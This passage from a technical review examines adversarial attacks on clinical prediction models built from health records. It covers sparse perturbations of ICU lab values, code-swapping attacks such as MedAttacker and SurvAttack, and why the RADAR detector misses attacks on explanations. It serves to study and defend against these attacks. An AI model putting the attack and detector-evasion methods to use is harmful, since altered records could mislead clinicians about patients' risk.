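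The last term adds up the sizes of all the changes and multiplies the total by λ, so every unit of change adds the same penalty. Suppose λ is 1, and raising one reading narrows the gap by 3 per unit while raising another narrows it by 0.5. The attack changes only the first reading, because each unit of change in the second would add 1 to the penalty and narrow the gap by only 0.5. If the penalty used squared changes instead, very small changes would add almost nothing to it, so the attack would slightly change nearly every cell in the grid.

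### Soft thresholding

To solve this, the group used the iterative soft thresholding algorithm. Each round first takes a step that narrows the gap between the scores and then pulls every change made so far back towards zero. If d is the difference between the altered and original value of a cell, the standard rule for the second step is

S_τ(d) = sign(d) · max(|d| − τ, 0)

where τ is the step size multiplied by λ. With τ at 0.02, a rise of 0.05 shrinks to 0.03, a fall of 0.08 shrinks to 0.06, and a rise of 0.01 disappears. Cells that barely affect the prediction go back to exactly their original values, which is how the attack keeps the number of altered cells low.

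The paper gives a one-sided formula, max(a − λ, 0), and applies it to the record itself. As written, this would lower every reading in every round. If the formula were applied to the differences instead, it would cancel every decrease, yet the published results include decreases in sodium and creatinine. The paper's verbal description fits the two-sided rule, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula, not the experiment.

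The attack stops when the prediction flips or after a maximum number of rounds. Sun and colleagues ran it on each patient with several values of λ, which gave them altered records to choose from, some with a few large changes and others with many small ones.

### Choosing the best attack and scoring the entries

To choose among these records, the group defined a perturbation distance score:

D = √( MAP² + 2 × PP² )

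MAP is the largest change to any cell, and PP is the share of the 912 cells that the attack alters. A lower score is better. If the largest change is 0.15 and the attack alters 3% of the cells (about 27), the score is √(0.0225 + 0.0018), or about 0.156.

The group doubled the weight of PP because they cared more about limiting the number of changes. In this example, though, PP contributes only 7% of the total under the square root. An attack that altered 10% of the cells (about 91) by at most 0.05 would score 0.150 and rank better, even though it changes more than three times as many entries. The choice of weight therefore affects which entries appear sensitive.

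The susceptibility score for a cell, such as sodium at hour 48, is the largest change to that cell in any patient multiplied by the share of patients in whom the attack altered it. Adding up the 48 hourly scores gives a total for each measurement.

One unusual patient can dominate this score. Suppose the attack alters a cell in 200 of 1,000 patients, by 0.02 in 199 of them and by 0.4 in the other. The score is then 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Without that one patient, it would be about 0.004. The group also calculated the average change for each cell, which is less sensitive to extremes, but did not use it in the score.

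### Which predictions flipped, and where

The attack flipped the prediction from survival to death for more than half of the patients whose survival the model had correctly predicted. Those patients made up roughly 76% of everyone in the data. The attack altered about 3% of cells and changed no reading by more than 0.15. The reported average change was less than 0.02. If that is the average over altered cells, most of the 27 or so changes were far smaller than the largest one. Flipping predictions from death to survival was harder.

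The table lists the five measurements with the highest susceptibility scores in each direction, and the one with the lowest. The figures after ± show the variation across the five versions of the model.

| Rank | Survival to death | Score | Death to survival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium | 0.64 ± 0.13 | Creatinine | 1.95 ± 0.46 |
| 2 | PaCO2 | 0.61 ± 0.13 | Sodium | 1.48 ± 0.21 |
| 3 | Bicarbonate | 0.57 ± 0.13 | Lactate | 0.72 ± 0.33 |
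| 4 | Glucose | 0.51 ± 0.12 | Bicarbonate | 0.56 ± 0.27 |
| 5 | Creatinine | 0.46 ± 0.15 | pH | 0.54 ± 0.15 |
| 19 | Diastolic blood pressure | 0.04 ± 0.03 | Temperature | 0.04 ± 0.02 |

In the first direction, the top scores are too close to tell which measurement ranks first. In the second, creatinine and sodium score well above the rest. Some measurements matter in only one direction. Lactate, for example, ranks third for flipping a prediction of death but sixteenth for flipping one of survival.

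A higher score can mean that a prediction is harder to flip, because the attack then has to make larger changes or alter more cells, and both raise the score. The 19 scores add up to 5.0 for flipping predictions from survival to death and 9.1 for death to survival, the harder direction. The scores are useful for comparing measurements within one direction, but even there a high score can come from a reading that the attack had to change a lot. A reading that flips the prediction after a tiny change would matter more to a doctor worried about small errors.

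The attack generally altered recent hours most, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the LSTM gradually losing information from older inputs. The single entries most susceptible to flipping a prediction from survival to death were PaCO2, albumin and glucose at hour 48, while sodium, respiratory rate and oxygen saturation tended to be more susceptible at earlier hours.

*Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021) offers some support for this, though it covers a different kind of attack on mortality models. Its LSTM resisted a planted trigger better than two simpler models did, and the researchers guessed that only the part of the trigger near hour 48 had much effect.

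The data preparation probably contributed too. Since the median series lasted 32 hours, about half of the patients had no real readings in the first 16 columns of the grid. The paper also does not state how long before death or discharge each series ends. If the series run to the end of the stay, the last columns for patients who died contain readings from their final hours. Those readings would help any model predict death, even one that retains information from earlier readings. They would also make death easier to predict than readings from a day or two earlier, when a warning could still help.

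### Later work on the same database

The closest work to a replication is *RADAR*, a paper by Wang, Tang and colleagues that is mainly about detecting altered records. They reused the processed data from the 2018 study, although their set contains 33,521 series instead of 37,559, and trained a very similar LSTM. Its AUROC was 0.812, well below the original 0.909, and they do not discuss the difference.

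Wang and colleagues' version of the 2018 attack flipped predictions with a largest change of 0.138 and a total change, summed over all cells, of 0.815. Without any penalty on the size of the changes, those figures rose to 0.427 and 3.672. Adding a second penalty to the first, based on the squared distance between the two records, reduced the total to 0.524. The original attack had therefore not found the smallest possible changes, and a better one might alter different entries.

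They also found that most of the change fell in recent hours and that predictions of death were harder to flip. They did not publish a ranking of the measurements, so nobody can use their results to check the order in the table. Because they used the same processed data, any distortion from the padding or the filled gaps would appear in both studies.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two directions to the rarity of deaths, which makes a model predict death only when it is very confident. That explanation does not fit the 2018 model, which was trained on equal numbers of deaths and survivors. Another possibility is that readings shortly before a death are so abnormal that the model usually classifies them with high confidence.

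Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery for Electronic Health Records via Adversarial Attack*, looked at patterns over time rather than single entries. Their method, TSAttack, uses the order of events in a record to build the attack. A second procedure then uses the altered records to find "susceptible temporal patterns", which they suggest could guide the monitoring of patients. They also tested TSAttack on MIMIC-III and report that it was a more effective attack. A pattern such as several days of rising creatinine would mean more to a doctor than one isolated entry, but the attack results don't show that these patterns help with monitoring patients.

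### How small is a change of 0.15?

A change of 0.15 means 15% of the range left after the group replaced outliers. They counted a reading as an outlier if it fell outside the middle half of all readings by more than 1.5 times the width of that half (the interquartile range). The remaining range is at most four interquartile ranges wide, so a change of 0.15 is at most 0.6 interquartile ranges, which is modest compared with the differences between patients.

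A change of 0.15 can still be large for one patient. If sodium runs from 125 to 155 mmol/L, as in the earlier example, 0.15 is 4.5 mmol/L, almost half the width of the healthy range. A rise from 138 to 142.5 would not look like an error, because both values are normal, but a doctor who saw it happen within an hour might well order another test.

For creatinine, the change could alter a diagnosis. Suppose the middle half of the readings lies between 0.7 and 1.5 mg/dL. The outlier rule would then replace every reading above 2.7 mg/dL, leaving a range of about 2.5 mg/dL. A change of 0.15 of that range would be almost 0.4 mg/dL, and a rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours is enough for doctors to diagnose acute kidney injury. In this example, the rule would also discard the true readings of many patients with kidney failure, who are among those most likely to die.

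Some altered records would also break the laws of chemistry. The acidity of blood depends on its bicarbonate and carbon dioxide:

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀( bicarbonate / (0.03 × PaCO2) )

With bicarbonate at 24 mmol/L and PaCO2 at 40 mmHg, pH is 7.40. If PaCO2 rises to 46 mmHg and bicarbonate stays the same, pH must fall to 7.34. The attack's objective doesn't enforce this relationship, so the attack can raise PaCO2 without changing pH. A simple program could detect the mismatch in the original blood results. It would work less well on the model's input grid, where filling gaps with averages already breaks the relationship in genuine records.

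So a change of 0.15 is small enough to produce believable individual values but not clinically negligible. Sun and colleagues did not ask clinicians to review the altered records. They also did not test random errors of the same size, which would have shown how often ordinary inaccuracy flips a prediction.

### Entries that nobody measured

Intensive-care monitors record heart rate continuously, but staff may take blood only a few times a day. If each of the 13 laboratory tests had four results in 48 hours, 572 of the 912 cells would contain averages instead of measurements. The attack treats these cells like any others, so it might mark sodium at hour 44 as susceptible when nobody drew blood then, leaving a nurse no result to recheck. The paper does not report how many of the altered cells held measurements.

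Real mistakes also affect the record differently from the attack, because an error in one measurement carries over into the filled cells. Suppose a laboratory reports one of four sodium results 0.15 too high. The patient's average rises by 0.0375, and so do the 44 cells filled with it. The changes add up to 1.8, more than twice the total that flipped predictions for Wang and colleagues, but they are spread over the whole row, while the attack targets the cells that most affect the prediction.

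In the examples from Sun and colleagues, a falsely high sodium reading several hours before the prediction pushed the model towards predicting survival, while one at hour 48 pushed it towards predicting death. If a badly calibrated machine read every sample too high, some of its errors would therefore cancel out.

Filling the gaps also hides information an attacker could use. Doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, so the absence of a result is informative. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, used the pattern of missing values to attack mortality models trained on MIMIC-III. The 2018 attack changes only numerical values, so its scores don't measure how sensitive a model is to when staff take measurements.

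Attacking only patients whose outcome the model had predicted correctly creates a further difficulty. That restriction suits measuring an attack, since a wrong prediction does not need flipping, but a doctor does not know which predictions are correct. When the model predicts death, the doctor would consult the scores for flipping death to survival, which the group calculated only from patients who died. Most patients with that prediction survive, and a recheck would be most useful for them because a bad reading might have caused the false alarm.

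The attack starts from the model's current prediction and never uses the true outcome, so the group could easily have run it on every patient. The excluded patients are probably closer to the decision boundary on average, so including them would probably have raised the share of predictions that flipped.

### The patient or the model

The claim that doctors should recheck susceptible entries depends on the scores reflecting something about the patient. The scores certainly reflect something about the model, because the attack uses the model's gradients. If another equally accurate model were susceptible to changes in different entries, a doctor using it would be told to recheck different entries for the same patient.

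In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), researchers trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All 15 were about equally accurate. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant. Of two LSTMs that differed only in their random starting point, one was far more sensitive to these changes, and the decisions that flipped in each model were mostly for different patients or different times.

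Those changes show that two equally accurate models can depend on different parts of a record, though the changes were not adversarial. Medical image models vary similarly. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) trained 50 copies of each model with different random starting weights in the last layer. For one model of breast ultrasounds, at least two copies gave different predictions for half of the images. For one model of blood cells, this happened with 1.2% of the images.

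Sun and colleagues got similar results from five versions of their model, each trained on a partly different set of patients. This suggests that the overall ranking of measurements is fairly stable, at least for one type of network and one way of preparing the data. But they tested each patient on only one version, so their results don't show whether the entries flagged for an individual patient are stable. Running the attack on several models and flagging only the entries that most of the attacks identify would be a better basis for advice.

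In one example, lowering a patient's creatinine helped flip the model's prediction from survival to death, although high creatinine is normally the bad sign because it points to failing kidneys. Very low creatinine can indicate muscle loss, but the attack alone doesn't show whether the model learned that pattern or the result is a quirk of the network near that patient's record.

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods for identifying which entries a model relies on, using MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. They removed the entries that each method marked as important and measured how far the predicted probability fell, then did the same with entries marked as unimportant. Three of the six methods did worse than choosing entries at random for some combinations of model and task. Integrated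 gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a blank record to the patient's, did better than random choice in all nine combinations.

The differences are just as large on MIMIC-III, the older database. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports how methods score when the entries they mark as important are removed, with higher scores being better. The methods scored between 0.008 and 0.085, and removing randomly chosen entries scored 0.006. Sun and colleagues did not compare their susceptible entries with randomly chosen ones in this way.

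Even a method that passed such a test would only identify the entries that affect the model's prediction. Researchers could find out whether the scores help clinicians by taking laboratory results that a hospital later corrected and checking whether the corrections changed the prediction more often for entries with high scores. If so, the scores would be useful for deciding what to recheck, whether or not they reflect the patient's biology.

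The group also proposed using the scores to decide how often to repeat blood tests, so that hospitals could save money on the ones that hardly affect the prediction. They did not test this, and it is the riskier suggestion because a test that hardly affects the prediction can still be essential for treating the patient. Potassium, for example, ranks only tenth and fourteenth in the two directions, but doctors monitor it because abnormal levels can stop the heart.

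## Swapping diagnosis codes in a patient's history

Sun and colleagues flipped mortality predictions by shifting measurements a small fraction of their range. Diagnosis codes have no such range, so an attacker can only add, remove or replace them.

An attacker also has far more changes to choose from. A heart failure model that appears in two of the studies below accepts up to 200 visits per patient and covers 4,130 codes, so a full record has 826,000 places where a code could be present or absent. An attacker can flip one in 826,000 ways, two in about 341 billion ways and three in about 94 quadrillion. Trying every combination is impossible, so much of the research has been about how to search them.

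Slopes are less useful to an attacker for diagnosis codes than for measurements. A model turns each code into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so an attacker with white-box access can treat a code as partly present and calculate how fast the predicted risk rises as its presence increases. But the slope describes only the effect of a small change, and a real code must go from absent to fully present. Suppose an attacker estimates from the slope that adding a code for anaemia would raise a patient's predicted risk by 30 percentage points. If the model's response levels off early, the actual rise might be 3 points. Attackers therefore tend to use slopes to shortlist codes, then test each one on the model itself.

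### LAVA

*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (An, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) presents LAVA, an early attack of this kind. It targets models with attention, a mechanism that gives some parts of a patient's history more weight than others. To choose which codes to change, LAVA combines these weights with a saliency map, which rates each code by how strongly it affects the model's output. The group designed LAVA to make as few changes as possible and to lower the chance that anyone would notice them.

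LAVA cut the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and recall is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. The area is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of patients who have the disease. A score of 0.08 would be no better than chance if 8% of the patients were ill, and worse than chance if more were. The area measures how well the model ranks the whole group, so it does not show how many individual predictions flipped.

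### When a quick search is enough

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, a different group from the one behind *RADAR*, asked what makes a model of codes easy to attack. They describe the attack as a choice of at most K changes, forming a set S, that maximises

g(S) = max over l ⊆ S of f(x with changes l)

Here f is the model's score for the wrong outcome, and l is whichever part of S works best.

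The simplest search is greedy. At each step, it adds the change that raises the score most, given the changes already made. This works well when changes have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. A classic result then guarantees that the greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value of g.

Neural networks usually lack this property, because two codes can matter much more together than apart. Wang and colleagues measure the problem with a submodularity ratio γ, which divides the sum of the gains from making each change alone by the gain from making them all together, in the worst case. If two codes raise the risk by 0.05 each but by 0.40 together, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25. The guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ), which is 22% in this example, and a greedy search might well pass over both codes because neither raises the risk much on its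 own.

The group proved that γ cannot fall below a certain level if the model's slopes change gradually, and that this level rises as the model gets smoother. Smoothness makes a quick search more reliable here, although it usually sounds like a safety feature.

The test used the health records of 7,314 patients and an LSTM that predicted heart failure with 93.2% accuracy. The attacks targeted 500 patients' records and could switch any code on or off in any visit. A slow greedy search, with up to an hour per patient, flipped all 500 predictions with an average of one change each. A faster search, which used gradients to shortlist changes and had to finish within a minute, flipped 98% with an average of 1.8 changes.

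The group also built two variants of the LSTM with nearly the same accuracy. One had only positive weights, which gives the attack diminishing returns, and the fast search needed 1.5 changes to flip its prediction. The other had random values in place of some weights, which made it less smooth, and the fast search needed 3.1. This fits the theory, but the less smooth model isn't safer. The slow search still flipped the prediction for every patient with about one change in all three versions, so the random weights had only made the weak point harder to find.

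Proving that a patient's prediction has no such weak point is also hard. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data*, Bao, Han and colleagues describe this kind of certification as NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) made the search much faster. Its attack, FEAT, mostly returns to codes that have worked before but sometimes tries ones it has used less. On records from the same 7,314 patients, with up to six changes allowed, FEAT succeeded 94% of the time and took about 20 queries and a third of a second per patient. A version without access to the model's gradients had the same success rate but needed about 7,100 queries and nearly three minutes.

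In both studies the attacker could use any code, and Wang and colleagues explicitly left it to later work to make sure that the altered data still made sense.

### MedAttacker

*MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) sets stricter conditions for the attacker, who sees only the model's risk score and can replace a code only with another from the same diagnostic category.

The attack first chooses a visit, then a code within it, then a substitute. To rate the visits, it gives the model a longer and longer history and records how much each visit v changes the risk score F:

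ξₜ = F(v₁, …, vₜ) − F(v₁, …, vₜ₋₁)

If the score is 0.40 after four visits and 0.65 after five, the fifth visit contributes 0.25. To rate a code c, the attack removes it from the full record V and measures the fall in the score:

ξ(c) = F(V) − F(V without c)

The attack turns these ratings into probabilities, then draws a visit and then a code at random, favouring those with high ratings. It tries up to ten substitutes from the code's category and keeps the one that moves the score furthest towards the wrong answer. (The printed formula always picks the largest rise in the score, which would work only for patients whom the model expects to stay healthy. In the paper's own example, the score falls.) The attack repeats this many times, and positions that led to large changes become more likely to be drawn again. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and its randomness gives the attack a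 chance to find pairs of codes that a greedy search would miss.

Although this is a black-box attack, it requires a good deal of access. Testing substitutes for five codes can take 50 queries in a single round. The attacker needs a system that returns an exact risk score for each altered history, and nobody can question the repeated queries.

Ye and colleagues used insurance claims, in which the codes also affect what the insurer pays. They had three datasets, for heart failure (12,320 patients), kidney disease (11,240) and dementia (9,540), and a quarter of the patients in each had the disease. Patients averaged about 40 visits, with four or five codes per visit. The attack could change up to five codes and reach no more than 20 visits. Five codes are about 3% of a typical history, close to the share of cells that Sun and colleagues altered.

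The group attacked three models. RETAIN is a recurrent network, like an LSTM, and reads visits one after another. SAnD is a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and processes all the visits in parallel. HiTANet makes particular use of the time between visits. The table gives the success rates, and averages for random swaps and for PWWS, a simpler attack the group borrowed from research on text.

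| Success rate, share of all test patients | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiTANet | 23.1% | 21.9% | 26.8% |
| RETAIN | 9.0% | 8.8% | 14.7% |
| SAnD | 3.5% | 12.9% | 4.4% |
| Average of the three | 11.8% | 14.6% | 15.3% |
| PWWS, average | 10.5% | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Random swaps, average | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Each success rate is the share of all test patients whom the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. It therefore equals the drop in accuracy, which was 26.8 percentage points for HiTANet on dementia. The results do not separate missed illnesses from false alarms.

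Chosen swaps did roughly ten times as much damage as random ones, but most of that advantage did not depend on reinforcement learning. PWWS, which doesn't use it, had a success rate within 1.3 percentage points of MedAttacker's on every dataset, and on kidney disease the difference was about four patients out of 1,686. When Ye and colleagues removed parts of their attack on HiTANet's heart failure predictions, picking substitutes at random lowered the success rate most, from 23.1% to 18.0%. Starting with equal probabilities for every position lowered it only to 22.2%.

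Access to more visits helped the attack slightly more than permission to change more codes. Success against HiTANet on heart failure rose to 30.5% with 15 changes instead of five, and to 31.3% with five changes spread over up to 40 visits instead of 20. The group therefore recommends limiting who can see patients' records. However, the version of *MedAttacker* published in 2022 describes the 20-visit limit as the maximum length of each test record. If that is right, raising the limit also gave the model a longer history to read, which may partly explain the extra success.

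### A white-box attack that did worse

Ye and colleagues also ran LAVA against RETAIN. LAVA can use the model's slopes, so it should have an advantage.

| Success rate against RETAIN | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA, white-box | 12.3% | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| MedAttacker, black-box | 9.0% | 8.8% | 14.7% |

LAVA did better than MedAttacker on two diseases but worse on dementia. Ye and colleagues suggest that the dementia dataset was too small for the model to learn its weights well, which made the slopes inaccurate. But a white-box attacker calculates the model's actual slopes, however badly it learned. More likely, slopes are a poor guide to the effect of swapping a whole code. A white-box attacker could also run MedAttacker, so RETAIN's vulnerability to a white-box attack on dementia is at least 14.7%, not LAVA's 11.4%.

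These rates are far below the 94% and 100% in the heart failure experiments by Bao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. The patients and models differed, but the rules probably account for much of the gap. MedAttacker chose from at most ten related codes at each position, while the other attacks could use any of 4,130. Running both kinds of attack on the same model would show how much protection the category rule gives.

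### Are swaps within a category harmless?

The category rule is meant to keep an altered record medically similar to the original. In the published example, HiTANet gave a patient with six visits a heart failure score of 0.70. Three swaps lowered the score to 0.33, changing the prediction to no heart failure.

The mildest of the three swaps replaced chronic airway obstruction with a type of chronic bronchitis. These conditions overlap, and many doctors would treat the two codes as nearly equivalent. Another swap replaced lumbago (low back pain) with a neck syndrome. Both are spinal complaints, but they affect different parts of the body and could lead to different scans or referrals.

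The third swap replaced the code for alcohol abuse at the second visit with 303.93, alcohol dependence in remission. That is a more serious diagnosis with a different history, and it conflicts with the rest of the record, which still lists alcohol abuse at the third and fourth visits. A doctor could explain this as a relapse, but might also suspect a mistake.

Some of the swaps change the medical meaning of the record. The swaps are still good evidence of a fault in the model, because none of them gives a doctor a reason to halve the estimated risk of heart failure, and past alcohol dependence would, if anything, raise it.

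Other swaps within a category would be worse. Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024), in *SurvAttack*, point out that type 1 and type 2 diabetes share a category, as do open and closed hip fractures. Replacing type 2 diabetes with type 1 could mislead a doctor about whether the patient can safely go without insulin. Replacing an open fracture with a closed one would contradict the original diagnosis, since a single fracture cannot be both.

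Their own attack targets models that estimate how long a patient has before acute kidney injury, using hospital records from 77,809 patients. It can add, remove or replace codes, subject to two plausibility checks. First, a new code must come from the same group as an existing one and often appear alongside it in other patients' records. Second, a neural network compares the original and altered histories, and their similarity must be at least 0.90, where 1 means identical.

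These checks let through some drastic changes. The attack most often added a diagnosis of heart attack, which it did in 12.4% of cases. In the paper's example, the attack made 11 changes to a history of 44 codes, and the network still gave the two versions a similarity score of 0.96. That network was trained to predict patient outcomes, so its similarity scores may bear little relation to a doctor's judgment. Neither *MedAttacker* nor *SurvAttack* had clinicians judge the altered records.

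Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues showed how far altered diagnosis codes can distort a model's ranking of patients by risk. They used the concordance index, which measures how often a model puts two patients in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. For one model, the attack reduced the index from 0.71 to 0.08, so the model ranked most pairs backwards, while random changes reduced it only to 0.64. But the attack could alter every patient's record and used the patients' true outcomes to decide whose risk to raise or lower. An outsider would rarely have that access or know those outcomes.

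The category rule suggests a simple defence. If a model received only the category of each diagnosis, swapping codes within a category would not change its input, and MedAttacker would fail. But the model would lose useful detail, such as the type of diabetes, and an attacker could still add or remove whole categories. Developers could limit the loss by keeping separate codes only where the difference matters to the prediction. Many of the 8,692 codes in the heart failure data probably belong to too few patients for a model to learn reliably what each one means.

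### Are Transformers safer?

Ye and colleagues advised developers to build health risk models from Transformers, based on their results. Their attack succeeded against SAnD, the Transformer, in less than 5% of patients in the heart failure and dementia data, compared with 9.0% and 14.7% for RETAIN. They suggest that errors build up in a recurrent network as it passes them from visit to visit, and that a Transformer avoids this by processing the visits in parallel.

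The pattern reversed for kidney disease, where MedAttacker succeeded on 12.9% of patients against SAnD and 8.8% against RETAIN. PWWS also succeeded more often against SAnD (14.2% versus 9.1%), as did random swaps (1.9% versus 0.6%). An explanation based only on how the networks process visits should apply to all three diseases.

HiTANet also counts against the advice, because it contains a Transformer and was still the easiest target on every dataset. Its heavy use of timing may explain its vulnerability, but if so, the details of a design matter more than whether it includes a Transformer.

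SAnD's low attack success rates on the other two diseases may also be due to poor predictions. Three-quarters of the patients did not have the disease, so a model that predicted "healthy" for almost everyone would be about 75% accurate, and its predictions would be very hard to flip. A less accurate model also gives the attacker fewer correct predictions to change, which lowers the success rate if it is calculated over the whole test set. A fair comparison would require each model's accuracy on sick and healthy patients separately, and several trained copies of each model to rule out differences due to the random starting point.

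The 2022 version of *MedAttacker* reports the same success rates but omits the advice to use Transformers, apparently because the group either reconsidered it or ran out of room. On this evidence, a hospital should not treat a Transformer as a defence.

### Newer models and newer codes

These results cover only some of the models hospitals might use now. RETAIN dates from 2016, SAnD from 2018 and HiTANet from 2020, and the survival models in *SurvAttack* are about as old, so the newer study, from December 2024, shows that a newer attack works on older designs. Pretraining on millions of patients' records would give a model many more examples of rare codes, which might make its response to them steadier, but this needs testing with the same limits on changes and queries.

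*MedAttacker*, FEAT and *SurvAttack* all used ICD-9 diagnosis codes, from the 1978 edition that American hospitals replaced in 2015. The current American edition has roughly five times as many codes, partly because it often records which side of the body is affected. An attacker working within one category would have more substitutes to choose from, and some swaps, such as a left wrist for a right one, should not affect a patient's risk of heart failure.

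## Whether altered health records can be detected

Every evasion attack described so far alters a patient's record, so a hospital could try to detect the change before acting on the prediction. In 2020 Wang and colleagues built a detector called RADAR for intensive-care records and reported that it caught more than 90% of altered ones. Other researchers have since distorted the explanation shown beside a prediction or corrupted a model's training data, and a detector like RADAR is poorly suited to catching either kind of attack.

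### A detector that rebuilds each record

The core of RADAR is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it approximately. Compression forces the network to rely on regularities in its training data, such as sodium changing slowly from hour to hour. If someone raises a single sodium reading by 4 mmol/L, the rebuilt record will tend to smooth out the jump. The distance between the submitted and rebuilt records is called the reconstruction error.

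Wang and colleagues used LSTMs that read the 48 hours forwards and backwards, so the network can rebuild hour 20 from the hours before and after it. They trained the network only on unaltered records, so developers of such a detector don't have to guess what an attack will look like.

RADAR also runs the mortality model on both versions of the record and measures how far the two predictions differ. Its last check is the model's uncertainty about the rebuilt record, measured as entropy:

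entropy = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the probability the model gives to outcome i. With two outcomes, entropy is 0.20 when the model gives one of them a 95% probability and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when each has a 50% probability. RADAR flags a record if any of the three measures exceeds its threshold.

An attack might raise a patient's predicted risk of death from 30% to 52%, just enough to flip the prediction. Rebuilding the record might then remove part of the change and lower the risk to 45%. The reconstruction error may be too small to notice, but the prediction's entropy is almost at its maximum because the risk is close to 50%. In the experiments, this uncertainty check accounted for most of the detection, and RADAR far outperformed MagNet, an earlier image detector that lacks the check.

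### What RADAR caught

The group tested RADAR on the MIMIC-III data described earlier, with thresholds that let 95% of unaltered records pass. They attacked the records with a refined version of the sparse attack by Sun and colleagues, using limits on the change ranging from 0.5 to 1.5. These limits probably apply to the total change, because a single reading on a 0-to-1 scale cannot change by more than 1.

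Larger changes were easier to detect, and the paper does not specify which size of change the 90% figure applies to. The group's most efficient attack needed a total change of only 0.524 on average to flip a prediction. The results at the lowest limit are therefore the most relevant, since an attacker has no reason to make a change three times as large as necessary.

The false-alarm rate is also unclear. The paper describes setting each threshold so that 95% of unaltered records pass that check. If the group set all three thresholds this way, the combined false-alarm rate could be from 5% to 15%, and would be about 14% if the checks were independent.

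When RADAR flags a record, it reverses the model's prediction, which is possible because there are only two outcomes. Wang and colleagues report that this did not reduce accuracy on unaltered records and sometimes improved it. Reversing predictions improves accuracy only if more than half of them were wrong, so when accuracy rose, the model had been wrong about most of the unaltered records that RADAR flagged. RADAR may therefore help identify doubtful predictions even when no one has attacked the model.

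Automatically reversing the prediction for a flagged record is still risky. An attacker who knew about this defence could make a correctly classified record look odd enough to be flagged, and the reversal would then make the prediction wrong.

### Changing the explanation instead of the prediction

Some clinical models show which entries in the record contributed most to a prediction. Razmi, Lou and colleagues (2023) showed in *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models Using Electronic Health Records* that small changes to a record can distort this explanation without changing the prediction. A doctor might see a correct warning that a patient is at high risk, with an explanation that points to the lungs when the model had relied on signs of kidney failure.

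They attacked RETAIN, one of the models that MedAttacker targeted, after training it on the same processed MIMIC-III data. The trained model had an AUROC of 0.92. RETAIN calculates an entry's contribution by multiplying its value by a weight for the hour and a weight for the measurement. These weights also determine the prediction, so an attacker who changes the explanation can easily flip the prediction by accident.

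The attack looks for an altered record X̃ that solves

min over X̃ of a‖Φ(X̃) − ω†‖ + γ‖X̃ − X‖₁ + b · max(0, Z_other − Z_c)

The first term is the distance between the altered record's explanation, Φ(X̃), and the one the attacker wants, ω†, which can come from another patient. The middle term limits the total change to the record. The last term is a penalty that applies only if another outcome's score, Z_other, exceeds the original prediction's score, Z_c. When it does, the algorithm halves a and doubles b until the original prediction returns.

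### Measuring a distorted explanation

A successful attack on an explanation is harder to count than a flipped prediction, because each explanation in this study consists of 912 contributions. Razmi and colleagues therefore measured whether the new explanation was closer to the attacker's target than to the original.

One measure compares two explanations by taking the K entries with the largest contributions in each and counting how many appear in both with the same sign. The sign matters because a treatment that lowers the predicted risk means something different from a reading that raises it. The score divides the altered explanation's matches with the target by its matches with the original, so six matches with the target and three with the original give a score of 2. A score above 1 favours the attacker because the altered explanation then matches the target more than the original.

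A variant makes this comparison separately for each hour and gives more weight to the hours that matter most, usually the latest. The group also used the Wasserstein distance, which treats two sets of contributions as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one into the other. For this measure, a ratio below 1 is better for the attacker.

By these measures the attack could move explanations towards the target, and it worked better when larger changes were allowed. But the ratio doesn't show how similar the explanations are. A score of 2 could mean that the altered explanation shares six entries with the target and three with the original, or only two and one, in which case it resembles neither. The group did not test whether doctors would notice the distortion or make different decisions because of it.

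### Why RADAR missed these attacks

The detector RADAR caught 100% of ordinary attacks on the RETAIN model but a much smaller share of the attacks on its explanations. An ordinary attack has to flip the prediction, and it usually stops just past the decision boundary, where the model is uncertain. An attack on the explanation keeps the original prediction, so two of RADAR's three checks may not flag it. The third check measures reconstruction error, but the attack changes few entries, which can add little to the total error for a whole record.

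The first version of the attack was easier to detect because it repeatedly crossed the model's decision boundary and came back, which left some altered records close to the boundary. Razmi and colleagues fixed this by requiring the original outcome to stay ahead by a margin of 0.8. A tighter limit on the total change also made the attack harder to detect, but reduced how much it distorted the explanation.

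As a defence, the group used an autoencoder like RADAR's to rebuild each record, then generated explanations from the rebuilt record instead of the submitted one. Rebuilding tends to remove a few large, isolated changes because the neighbouring hours still hold the original pattern. In a test on 100 records, this restored explanations better than SmoothGrad, a standard defence that adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting explanations.

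The cleaning step could also remove real clinical changes, a risk the group did not measure. A patient's potassium may jump within an hour, and an autoencoder that smooths out the jump would remove the reading a doctor most needs to see in the explanation. The group also did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it and could look for changes that the autoencoder would not remove.

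### Backdoors that match real records

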